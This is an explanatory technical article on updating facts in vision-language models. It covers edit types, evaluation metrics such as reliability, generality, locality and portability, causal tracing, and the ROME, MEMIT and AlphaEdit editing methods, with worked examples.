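# Updating what multimodal models know when new facts replace old ones

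## What a multimodal model stores and what it means to update it

A multimodal model is a neural network that works with more than one kind of input, such as text together with images or sound. The most studied kind is the vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. During training, a multimodal model learns many facts, such as who a person is, what post that person holds, and what a road sign means. These facts are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the model can use them to answer questions without being given them in the prompt. Its stored knowledge ends at the knowledge cut-off, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing.

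Some of what a model learns in training later stops being true. Viktor Orbán ceased to be Prime Minister of Hungary on 9 May 2026, and *BlindToChange* (2026) uses this change to test whether AI agents check facts that may be out of date. A model trained on earlier data will keep naming him as prime minister until someone intervenes. The intervention can be as large as a new training run or as small as a line in the prompt. Knowledge editing falls between these two and makes a small, targeted intervention to change the model's answer on a chosen fact.

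### From a photograph to an answer

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes what the patch shows. A projector, usually a few small layers, converts those vectors into inputs for the language model. The language model processes these inputs together with the question and generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the largest model described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), nearly all the parameters are in the language model, which has 235 billion, compared with about 400 million in the vision encoder. The projector is a two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token.

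Now give such a model a photograph of a person and ask, "What position does this person hold?" Fu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *MMKU-Bench*, use this question as their example of an answer that ages. It never names the person. The model has to recognise who is in the picture and then recall what post that person holds. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, write the two pieces separately and then join them:

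$$(i,e)\times_{e=s}(s,r,o)=(i,r,o)$$

Here *i* is the image and *e* is the entity the model recognises in it. The triple *(s, r, o)* is the stored fact, made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Orbán, position held, Prime Minister of Hungary). The user sees only the joined result on the right, so they cannot tell from a wrong answer whether the model misidentified the entity or stored the wrong fact.

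An edit can go wrong in the same hidden way. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model that mistakes Lionel Messi in a photograph for the footballer Alexis Mac Allister and therefore names the wrong club. An edit could correct the answer by teaching the model, falsely, that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami. The model would then name the right club for the photograph but be wrong about Mac Allister.

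In *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that an edit can change the name a model gives for a photograph without changing whom it recognizes. They edited models to name the person in a photograph differently, then asked about that person's life, such as which university he attended. After an edit with MEND, a method in which an auxiliary network computes the change to the weights, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 gave the new name 99.0% of the time. But it still answered the follow-up questions with facts about the original person 92.1% of the time, compared with 92.2% before the edit.

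*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) put 1,257 questions about pictured entities to four recent models that reason before answering. Misrecognition accounted for 76.3% of the wrong answers, and the models answered 84.9% of those correctly once the question named the entity. Roughly two-thirds of all the errors were therefore not due to a missing fact. The questions were not about changed facts, but the same problem limits updating, because even a perfectly edited fact goes unused when the model fails to recognise the subject.

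A model can also recognize the subject of an image but fail to recall a fact about it. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 vision-language models, using only images whose subject the model identified correctly. It compared each model with its underlying language model, which got the same question with the subject named in text. Eleven of the 14 recalled less from the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, answered 19% of questions correctly, against 30% for its language model. The paper's explanation is that the weaker models form the subject's identity only in their middle layers, after the early layers that look up facts. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has the same three-part design but did slightly better from images than from text, so the weakness is not inherent to the design.

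In the running example, someone may update the person's post correctly in the language model, check it with a typed question that names the person, and still get a wrong answer when asking about the photograph. Zhang and colleagues call the missing property consistency, meaning that editing a fact in text should also change the answer to the matching image question.

### Corrections, additions, replacements and rules

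People use "update" to mean several things. A correction fixes an answer that was never right. *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) opens with the example of a model that mistakes a barrier in a picture for a ladder. An addition supplies a new fact that the model had learned nothing about. To find such facts, Fu and colleagues compared copies of Wikipedia from February and November 2025 and extracted what was new.

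A replacement updates a fact that the model learned correctly but that has since changed. The old answer is still in the weights, and it may interfere with the new one or make it easier to learn; only experiments can show which. Real replacements are hard to collect in bulk, so benchmark builders often invent them. Fu and colleagues took questions that two models already answered correctly and had GPT-4o write a different answer to each. Their replaced facts mostly concern plants, birds and other natural subjects, where real answers seldom change. Such items test whether a method can overwrite a stored answer, but they are a weaker guide to what happens when a minister changes office and much else the model has stored about that minister stays true.

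A replaced fact also remains true of its own time. Orbán was prime minister of Hungary in 2015, whoever holds the office now. *MINED* (2025) includes questions with dates in them, such as who ran the pictured company in 1982. A good update changes the answer for the present and keeps the old answer for the period when it was true. An edit that only swaps one answer for another risks making the model wrong about the past.

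Rules are harder still to update, because a rule applies to cases that nobody has listed. If a country gives a road sign a new meaning, the model must interpret every photograph of that sign differently, whatever the street or weather. Similarly, when a clinical guideline changes, the model must change its advice for every patient the change covers. In a case from *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), a 2024 European urology guideline recommended considering the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan. The updated version keeps the treatment history but no longer presents the drug as a recommended option.

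Text-only experiments show that an edit can change only part of a rule. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) altered rules of mathematics and physics, for instance changing the geometric mean from √(ab) to √(a+b). An edited model should then state the new formula, describe it in words and calculate 5 from 16 and 9. The researchers traced formulas and descriptions to earlier layers and worked instances to middle layers, so an edit in a single place tends to miss part of the rule.

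Giving a model the new rule in its prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it, either. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the revised guideline. When new guidance replaced old, Qwen3-4B recognised the change in 94.5% of its answers but fully applied it to the recommendation in only 41.1%. Across all kinds of revision, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers and fully applied it in 77.9%.

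### Why not simply train again?

Full retraining is too expensive for most changes. Qwen3-VL was pretrained on about 2.2 trillion tokens, starting from an already trained language model, and then went through several more training phases. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, judges retraining on that scale impractical for frequent updates.

Cheng and colleagues identify two risks in the obvious shortcut of training briefly on the new fact alone. The model may fit the few examples too closely, and it may lose other things it has learned. Researchers have described this loss since 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting, a sharp decline in earlier knowledge or skills when a network trains on new material. It can be drastic in vision-language models. After Fu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of InternVL2.5-8B on replaced facts, its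 score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture, fell from 89.6 to 49.9, about what guessing would score.

A model that fails to recall an old fact straight after an update may still store it, so a single test at that point can overstate what was lost. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people only. In one set-up, recall of some of the old biographies collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw them again, and then slowly declined. They attribute the collapse to a shift that moved all the old representations in a common direction, hiding the facts without erasing them. With a different mix of new facts, recall of the old ones declined steadily.

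Updating a model involves a trade-off between learning new things and keeping old ones, which the literature calls plasticity and stability. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of teaching medical exam questions to a small text-only model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B. Updating only the few memory rows that each batch of examples used most raised the exam score by 2.5 percentage points, and scores on two tests of older abilities stayed within about a point of their starting values. Full fine-tuning and LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank addition to them, gained more on the exam questions, but their scores on both tests of older abilities drifted clearly.

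The methods for updating a model fall into five families, each striking this bargain differently:

- Weight edits compute a small change to selected weights, in some methods by solving an equation for the layer that appears to hold the fact.
- Added modules leave the original weights alone and give the new material extra parameters of its own.
- External memory keeps the edits outside the network; in the method SERAC, a classifier decides whether a question concerns a stored edit and, if so, hands it to a second model.
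- Continued training runs ordinary training further on material about the change, over all the weights or through LoRA, often with some older data mixed in to limit forgetting.
- Evidence in the prompt alters no weights at all, since a user or a search system supplies the new fact along with the question.

### Measuring an edit

Researchers mainly use four measures. Cheng and colleagues set out three of them for vision-language models, and *VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) added portability. An edit consists of an image $i_e$, a question $x_e$ and the new answer $y_e$. For an image $i$ and a question $x$, the original model's answer is $f(i,x;\theta)$ and the edited model's is $f(i,x;\theta_e)$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all edits and test questions.

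Reliability is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the very question that was the target:

$$M_{\text{rel}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(i_e,x_e;\theta_e)=y_e\}\big]$$

Generality asks whether the new answer survives a change of wording $x_r$ (text generality) or a different image $i_r$ of the same thing (image generality):

$$M_{\text{gen}}^{\text{text}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(i_e,x_r;\theta_e)=y_e\}\big],\qquad M_{\text{gen}}^{\text{image}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(i_r,x_e;\theta_e)=y_e\}\big]$$

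Cheng and colleagues' version compares these answers with the edited model's answer to the original question instead of with $y_e$. The two versions give the same score when the edit worked, but under their formula an edit that changed nothing could also get a perfect score.

Locality is the share of unrelated inputs on which the answer stays as it was, whether the input is text alone, $x$, or an image with a question, $(i_v,x_v)$:

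$$M_{\text{loc}}^{\text{text}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x;\theta_e)=f(x;\theta)\}\big],\qquad M_{\text{loc}}^{\text{image}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(i_v,x_v;\theta_e)=f(i_v,x_v;\theta)\}\big]$$

Portability uses a question $x_p$ that depends on the edited fact without asking for it, and whose correct answer is $y_p$:

$$M_{\text{port}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(i_e,x_p;\theta_e)=y_p\}\big]$$

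Every measure depends on an edit scope, the set of inputs for which the edit should change the answer. Generality and portability measure the model's answers on inputs inside the scope, and locality measures them on inputs outside it.

Scores depend heavily on how the benchmark's builders chose the test questions. For image generality, Cheng and colleagues generated new pictures with an image model, while Huang and colleagues used second photographs of the same entity and checked them by hand. For image locality, Huang and colleagues picked images that resemble the edited one, which is a much harder test than random pictures. Huang and colleagues' edits also change recognition rather than a stored fact. They teach the model to call Messi "Ronaldo" and then ask where the pictured man plays, expecting Saudi Arabia instead of the USA. A good score on that test is little direct evidence that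 a method can update who holds a post. Scores also depend on which answers each study counts as equal in the formulas. Fu and colleagues accept any output that contains the right answer, while other studies use another language model as judge or apply teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct preceding tokens.

The following example is invented and scored by hand. Ilse Marrow, a diplomat, moves from the embassy in Japan to the embassy in Brazil, and someone edits the model to reflect the move, using one photograph of her.

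| Measure | Test question | Before the edit | After the edit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Edited photograph: "What position does this person hold?" | Ambassador to Japan | Ambassador to Brazil | 1 |
| Text generality | Same photograph: "Which post does this woman occupy?" | Ambassador to Japan | Ambassador to Brazil | 1 |
| Image generality | Another photograph of Marrow, original question | Ambassador to Japan | Ambassador to Brazil | 1 |
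| Text locality | No image: "What is the capital of Australia?" | Sydney | Sydney | 1 |
| Image locality | Photograph of a different diplomat, original question | Ambassador to Canada | Ambassador to Brazil | 0 |
| Portability | Edited photograph: "In which capital does this person work?" | Tokyo | Tokyo | 0 |

The model answers the three direct questions about Marrow correctly, and an evaluation limited to those would report complete success. But the edit also changed its answer about the other diplomat, perhaps by attaching "Ambassador to Brazil" to any portrait that comes with this question. The model answers "Tokyo" when the correct answer is Brasília, so it hasn't applied Marrow's new post to a question that depends on it. Its answer about Australia is wrong but passes, because locality measures whether behaviour stayed the same, not whether it was accurate. *SAKE* (2025), a benchmark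 for models that take in sound, makes this explicit. Averaging the two locality results would give 0.5 and hide that all the damage is on the image side. The six questions don't cover where Marrow served before, or what post she holds when the question gives her name and no photograph.

The measures also trade off against one another. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a method that puts examples in the prompt reached near-perfect generality but severely reduced locality. The memory method GRACE, by contrast, preserved almost everything but barely extended the edit beyond the question it was made for. Editing left most answers to the portability questions unchanged.

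Different kinds of study catch different failures. Theory and measurements inside a model can explain why a change spreads or stays contained, though often only in small or text-only models. Single-edit experiments show whether a method can change an answer, and stricter re-tests show whether the change holds when the model writes freely. Long series of edits reveal cumulative damage, while training experiments measure how much a model's existing skills decline as it learns new facts. Comparing replaced facts with new ones isolates the effect of already having an old answer stored. Conflict experiments give the model a fact that contradicts one it has stored. Observing released models comes closest to real use, but little is known about what went into their training.

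## Theory and internal measurements: how a fact is stored and overwritten

Editing a fact in a model's weights requires deciding which weights to change and by how much. In the best-known editing methods, both choices come from a theory developed on text-only models. In this theory, certain layers work like a lookup table that takes in a pattern representing the subject and returns stored facts about it. An edit rewrites one entry in the table. The theory gives an exact formula for the edit, and the formula also predicts which other answers the edit will disturb.

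### Causal tracing

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes a vector called a hidden state for each token at each layer. Each layer adds the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and then the output of a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. GPT-2 XL, a text-only model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 480 hidden states. Causal tracing measures which of these matter when the model recalls a fact.

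Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
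3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean value. The rest of the computation continues from there.

If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of the correct answer in the three runs, with $h$ the restored state, then

$$\text{total effect}=P-P_*,\qquad \text{indirect effect of }h=P_{*,h}-P_*$$

A state with a large indirect effect carries enough information to restore the answer while much of the network is still computing from noisy inputs. Repeating the third run for every state maps the indirect effect across the whole grid.

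Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could recall, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. States in the top layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from them. Meng and colleagues then restored only the feed-forward outputs or only the attention outputs, ten layers at a time because a single layer's output had a negligible effect. At the last token of the name, restoring the feed-forward outputs recovered 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6.

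They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers look up facts about a subject once the model has read its full name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. This pattern holds on average, but not in every case. When the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the word "Mitsubishi" was decisive and "Electric" hardly mattered. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in four text models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, so the pattern isn't confined to GPT-style models.

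### A feed-forward layer as a linear memory

A trace shows which states carry information about the subject, but an editor needs to know what to do to the weights. Inside a feed-forward network, a first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the hidden state into a long vector $k$. A second matrix $W$ turns $k$ into the output $v$, which the layer adds to the hidden state:

$$v=Wk$$

Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. The vector $k$ is a key that represents the subject, and $v$ is the value stored under it. Suppose the columns of $K$ are all the keys in the memory and the columns of $V$ are their values. If $W$ stores these pairs with the smallest possible squared error, it satisfies

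$$WKK^\top=VK^\top$$

When the keys are all perpendicular to one another, each retrieves exactly its own value. A layer that stores more facts than its keys have dimensions can't keep all the keys perpendicular, so some overlap, and changing the value stored under one key also changes what the keys overlapping it retrieve.

The matrix $C=KK^\top$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys. It is large in directions that many keys use and small in directions that few use. Nobody can list everything a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ by passing Wikipedia text through the model and recording the keys it produced.

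### ROME: inserting one fact

Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, adds a new pair $(k_*,v_*)$ to this memory. It first computes both vectors without changing any weights. To get $k_*$, Meng and colleagues put 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name, record the key at the last token of the name each time and average the results. To get $v_*$, they use gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after its city changes.

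The edit itself is a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W}\|\hat WK-V\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat Wk_*=v_*$$

Introducing a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat WC=VK^\top+\Lambda k_*^\top$$

The original weights satisfy $WC=VK^\top$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $(\hat W-W)C=\Lambda k_*^\top$, and because $C$ is symmetric, $\Delta W=\hat W-W=\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. The condition $\hat Wk_*=v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$, and the update is

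$$\Delta W=\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

This is one column vector times one row vector, a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

The formula also shows what happens to every other input. If some other prompt produces the key $q$, its output changes by

$$\Delta W q=g(q)\,(v_*-Wk_*),\qquad g(q)=\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}q}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The edit pushes every output in the same direction, and only the distance $g(q)$ varies. For the edited key, $g$ is exactly 1. Good generality requires $g$ to stay near 1 for rewordings, and good locality requires it to be near 0 for unrelated inputs.

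Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their benchmark of false statements to insert. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that the edit should not have changed, the correct answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the edited prompts but only 40.4% on the similar subjects. These scores compare the probabilities of two answers, which is an easier test than having the model write the new answer itself.

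An edit also works in only one direction. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is in a different city doesn't change its answer to a question about that city's landmark, because that question has a different subject and therefore uses a different key.

In a model that reads from left to right, the key comes from the state at the end of a name, so it can't depend on the words that follow. "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" and "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not" therefore produce the same key at the name. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that edited models tend to give the new answer to both, and the shared key may help explain why.

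### MEMIT: inserting many facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. With thousands of facts, the demand that every new key return its value exactly would produce conflicts or severe damage, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced the method MEMIT, replaces the strict condition with a compromise. Let $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and $K_0$ and $V_0$ those of a sample of facts to preserve:

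$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat WK_1-V_1\|^2+\|\hat WK_0-V_0\|^2$$

The original weights already fit the preserved pairs, so setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta W=(V_1-WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},\qquad C=K_0K_0^\top$$

For a single new fact, MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s=k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$, so it points in the same direction but is shorter. This disturbs unrelated outputs less but leaves the edit incomplete. Relative to the change the edit achieves, each unrelated output moves as much as it does under ROME.

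MEMIT makes up for shorter steps by spreading the work over several layers. In GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. The target value $v^L$ is for the last of these layers, $L$, and each layer $l$ aims to supply a share of the gap between the target and the current hidden state $h^L$:

$$r^l=\frac{v^L-h^L}{L-l+1}$$

Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 closes a fifth of what is left, and so on, so each layer closes an equal share of the original gap. For 10,000 edits to GPT-J, computing the target values took about 6.5 hours and updating the weights took another 0.9 hours.

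Editing several facts about the same subject in one batch creates a problem. Such batches are common because one real-world change often alters several facts, as when a new ambassador has a new post, a new city and new colleagues. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) points out that MEMIT's keys depend on the subject and the words before it, so these edits can have nearly identical keys but different target values. If two edits have exactly the same key, the layer minimizes the squared error by returning the average of their target values, which may express neither fact.

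### AlphaEdit: keeping away from other keys

ROME and MEMIT discourage changes in directions that preserved keys use, but they don't forbid them. *AlphaEdit* (2024) forbids them by passing every update through a projection matrix $P$ that removes those directions. If $PK_0=0$, then

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

and the preserved keys retrieve exactly what they did before, whatever $\Delta$ is. The preservation term in MEMIT's objective is then redundant, and AlphaEdit drops it. In its place come a penalty on the size of the update and a penalty on changes to the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits:

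$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\|^2+\|\Delta P\|^2+\|\Delta PK_p\|^2$$

With $R=V_1-WK_1$, the solution is

$$\Delta P=RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P+K_1K_1^\top P+I)^{-1}$$

*EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) computes $P$ from a singular value decomposition of $K_0K_0^\top$. The decomposition splits the key space into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how heavily the preserved keys use it. The directions whose singular values fall below a threshold, for example 0.01, form the columns of $\bar U$, and $P=\bar U\bar U^\top$.

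The threshold is necessary because real keys leave hardly any direction completely unused. Earlier methods depend on this coverage. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) notes that for keys with 6,400 entries, MEMIT can invert its matrix only if the preserved and edited keys together include 6,400 independent ones, enough to cover every direction. When the preserved keys cover every direction, AlphaEdit has no exact null space to use, so its guarantee is approximate in practice and how much it protects depends on the threshold. *FisherEdit* (2026) asks whether AlphaEdit preserves knowledge because of the projection, or instead because of the threshold or the penalty on update size.

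The guarantee also covers only the facts whose keys are in the sample. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) stresses that AlphaEdit computes the projector once, from a fixed sample, and that the space it leaves free is finite. Later edits aren't in that sample, so the penalty on $K_p$, not the projector, has to protect them. After each batch of edits, Lyu and colleagues' alternative removes from the projector the directions that batch used, which protects earlier edits but leaves less room for new ones.

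### A worked example

An example with two-entry keys makes the three kinds of protection easy to compare. Let the edited key be $k_*=(1,0)$, an unrelated key be $k=(0.6,0.8)$ and a paraphrase's key be $p=(0.96,0.28)$. All three have length 1. The edited key overlaps the paraphrase's key by 0.96 and the unrelated key by 0.6.

With $C=I$, the identity matrix, the edit does not depend on which directions other facts use, and $g(q)$ is the overlap between $q$ and $k_*$. The unrelated output moves by 0.60 of the intended change and the paraphrase output by 0.96.

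Now suppose the background text contains the unrelated key often, so that $C=I+9kk^\top$. Its inverse is $I-0.9kk^\top$, which gives

$$C^{-1}k_*=(1,0)-0.9\times0.6\times(0.6,0.8)=(0.676,-0.432)$$

$$g(k)=\frac{0.6\times0.676-0.8\times0.432}{0.676}\approx0.09,\qquad g(p)=\frac{0.96\times0.676-0.28\times0.432}{0.676}\approx0.78$$

Projecting $k$ out with $P=I-kk^\top$ eliminates the interference. The edited key becomes $Pk_*=(0.64,-0.48)$, which is perpendicular to $k$, so the unrelated output doesn't move. If the update is scaled so that the edited key still gets the full change, the paraphrase gets $(0.96\times0.64-0.28\times0.48)/0.64=0.75$ of that change.

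| Protection for the unrelated key | Movement of unrelated output | Movement of paraphrase output |
|---|---|---|
| None, $C=I$ | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Covariance, $C=I+9kk^\top$ | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Exact projection | 0 | 0.75 |

An edit interferes more with another fact when their keys overlap more, and protecting other facts can make the edit generalize less well. Here, the paraphrase loses a fifth of its change because its key overlaps the protected key by 0.80, so removing the protected direction also removes much of what the paraphrase shares with the edit. The loss depends on where the paraphrase key lies. A paraphrase key on the other side of the edited one, at $(0.96,-0.28)$, would move by 1.17 under exact projection, slightly more than intended.

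The projection also shortens the edited key to 0.8 of its length, so the weights must change by 25% more to produce the same output. AlphaEdit penalises large changes, so it would produce a weaker edit instead. With its penalty as written above and no earlier edits, the edited output would move by $0.64/1.64$, or 0.39 of the intended change, compared with 0.50 without the projection.

Keys in real models have thousands of entries, so an edit can avoid affecting other facts much more easily than in this example. The numbers also measure only the change in one layer's output, and the model's answer changes only when that change is large enough to make a different token the most likely. A change of 0.60 can therefore leave an unrelated answer intact, and a change of 0.75 can be too small to update the answer to a paraphrased question.

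### Where vision-language models keep visual facts

When someone shows a model a photograph and asks "What position does this person hold?", the question contains no name at which to compute a key. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, adapted causal tracing to this case in LLaVA and a multimodal version of Phi-2. Ordinary noise did not work because a subject's name usually takes up fewer than five tokens, while LLaVA turns an image into 576. After the researchers corrupted them all, restoring a few states did not bring back a clear signal.

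They left the image intact and changed the words that refer to it. With a photograph of the Space Needle, for example, they replaced "this building" in the question with "Taj Mahal", so that the model no longer needed the photograph. This lowered the probability of "Seattle". They then restored layers one at a time or in small groups to see which ones raised it again.

In LLaVA-7B, feed-forward layers 1 to 4 had the largest effect. In the text model Vicuna-7B, which answered text versions of the questions, layers 4 to 7 did. When a question added a condition in words, such as the year of a film, middle layers mattered as well as early ones. Basu and colleagues traced information from the image by measuring how much each token contributes to another through attention. In the first attention layer, the phrase that refers to the image received the largest contributions from the last 36 or so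 image tokens. Attention in layers 16 and 17 then passed information from this phrase to the end of the question.

Later experiments cast doubt on whether the identity of the pictured subject travels so early. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the subject of one photograph, but partway through processing replaced the hidden states of all its image tokens with those from another photograph. When the two subjects were of different types, such as a person and a logo, and the swap came at any layer up to 14 of the model's 32, the model always named the second subject. It began to favor the first subject only when the swap came around layer 20. In two versions of a related model, LLaVA-MORE-8B, this change came at about layers 17 and 24. The information that early attention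 layers had taken from the first photograph was therefore not enough to determine the answer. This is stronger evidence about timing than attention contributions, which measure how much information tokens pass on but not whether it affects the answer. However, Cohen and colleagues traced how a model names a subject, while Basu and colleagues traced how it recalls facts about one.

Venhoff and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, also traced facts, and their results disagree more directly with those of Basu and colleagues. They added noise to the image tokens and used gradients to estimate how much each layer contributed to the answer. Three LLaVA models showed no early site, only a later one at the end of the question. The text models they were built on had both sites, as did Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B when they answered from images.

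Part of this disagreement may come from what each group corrupted. Basu and colleagues changed the referring phrase, so restoring early states at that phrase may partly show where the model links "this building" to the one in the picture. Venhoff and colleagues corrupted the picture, which is closer to Meng and colleagues' test of how a model retrieves a fact about a subject.

Two further experiments support the view that LLaVA identifies the subject too late for the early lookup. Venhoff and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the pictured object from the hidden states at each layer. The classifiers did poorly until the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models but did well from the first layers in Gemma and Qwen. They then copied the feed-forward outputs that the text model produces for a typed name into LLaVA's early layers. This recovered 35% of the accuracy that LLaVA had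 lost relative to the text model, compared with 16% when the outputs were copied to random positions. The missing lookup therefore explains some of the gap but not most of it.

Even when a model identifies a subject early, it can still answer questions less accurately from a photograph than from a name. Cohen and colleagues froze the image tokens of LLaVA-MORE-8B at the point where they enter the language model, and one version could still name almost half of the subjects it normally recognised. For subjects it identified within the first few layers, this version answered 23.4% of factual questions correctly from the photograph and 41.7% from the name, a gap no smaller than for subjects it identified late. The identity also has to reach the question's tokens in time for the model to use it.

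One way around the problem is to have the model write the name before it answers, so that later tokens can use the same lookup as for a typed question. When Venhoff and colleagues prompted models to reason in text first, Pixtral-12B's score rose from 36% to 48%, slightly above the 45% its text model scored with the same prompt. LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't improve.

This work suggests that an edit to a typed name will carry over to photographs better in some models than in others. A ROME edit responds to the key at the end of a typed name, and a LLaVA model may never produce that key in its early layers when it processes a photograph. The edit is more likely to carry over in Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where names and images use similar sites. This is a prediction, because neither Venhoff and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues edited their models.

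Basu and colleagues did edit theirs. Their method, MultEdit, takes its key from the last token of the referring phrase and changes one early feed-forward layer:

$$\min_{\hat W}\|\hat Wk_*-v_*\|^2+\lambda\|\hat W-W\|^2$$

On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, editing the model raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82, and to 0.76 on reworded versions of the questions. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. Edits that added facts about rare landmarks did about as well.

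The solution to this objective is $\Delta W=(v_*-Wk_*)k_*^\top/(k_*^\top k_*+\lambda)$, which corresponds to the first row of the worked example. It limits the size of the change but does not account for which directions other facts use. The edit is most likely to damage the answer to the same question about a different photograph, because the words are identical and the keys differ only in the image information that the phrase carries. Basu and colleagues drew their unrelated questions from other datasets, which is an easier test.

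Adding a covariance matrix doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues found that image activations are so much larger than text activations that they dominate statistics pooled over both, which weakens the protection of text.

Locating the subject in an image may not help an editor much. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, traced vision encoders and found that the image tokens with the strongest effect on the answer often lie outside the object in question.

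### Tracing and the choice of layer

MultEdit's success in the early layers may not show that the facts are stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of inference on text and found that it doesn't hold. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly and edited each one with ROME at several layers. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work better at layers where the trace for that fact is strong.

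The strength of a fact's trace at a layer did not predict how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest traces outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but the edits still worked.

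This result arises partly because ROME works well at almost every layer. On average it achieved over 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for a trace to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection when they scored rewordings and neighbouring subjects instead, and when they used other editing methods, another dataset and GPT-2 XL. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the correct answer from a noisy prompt, as tracing does. Even in the most favourable case, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

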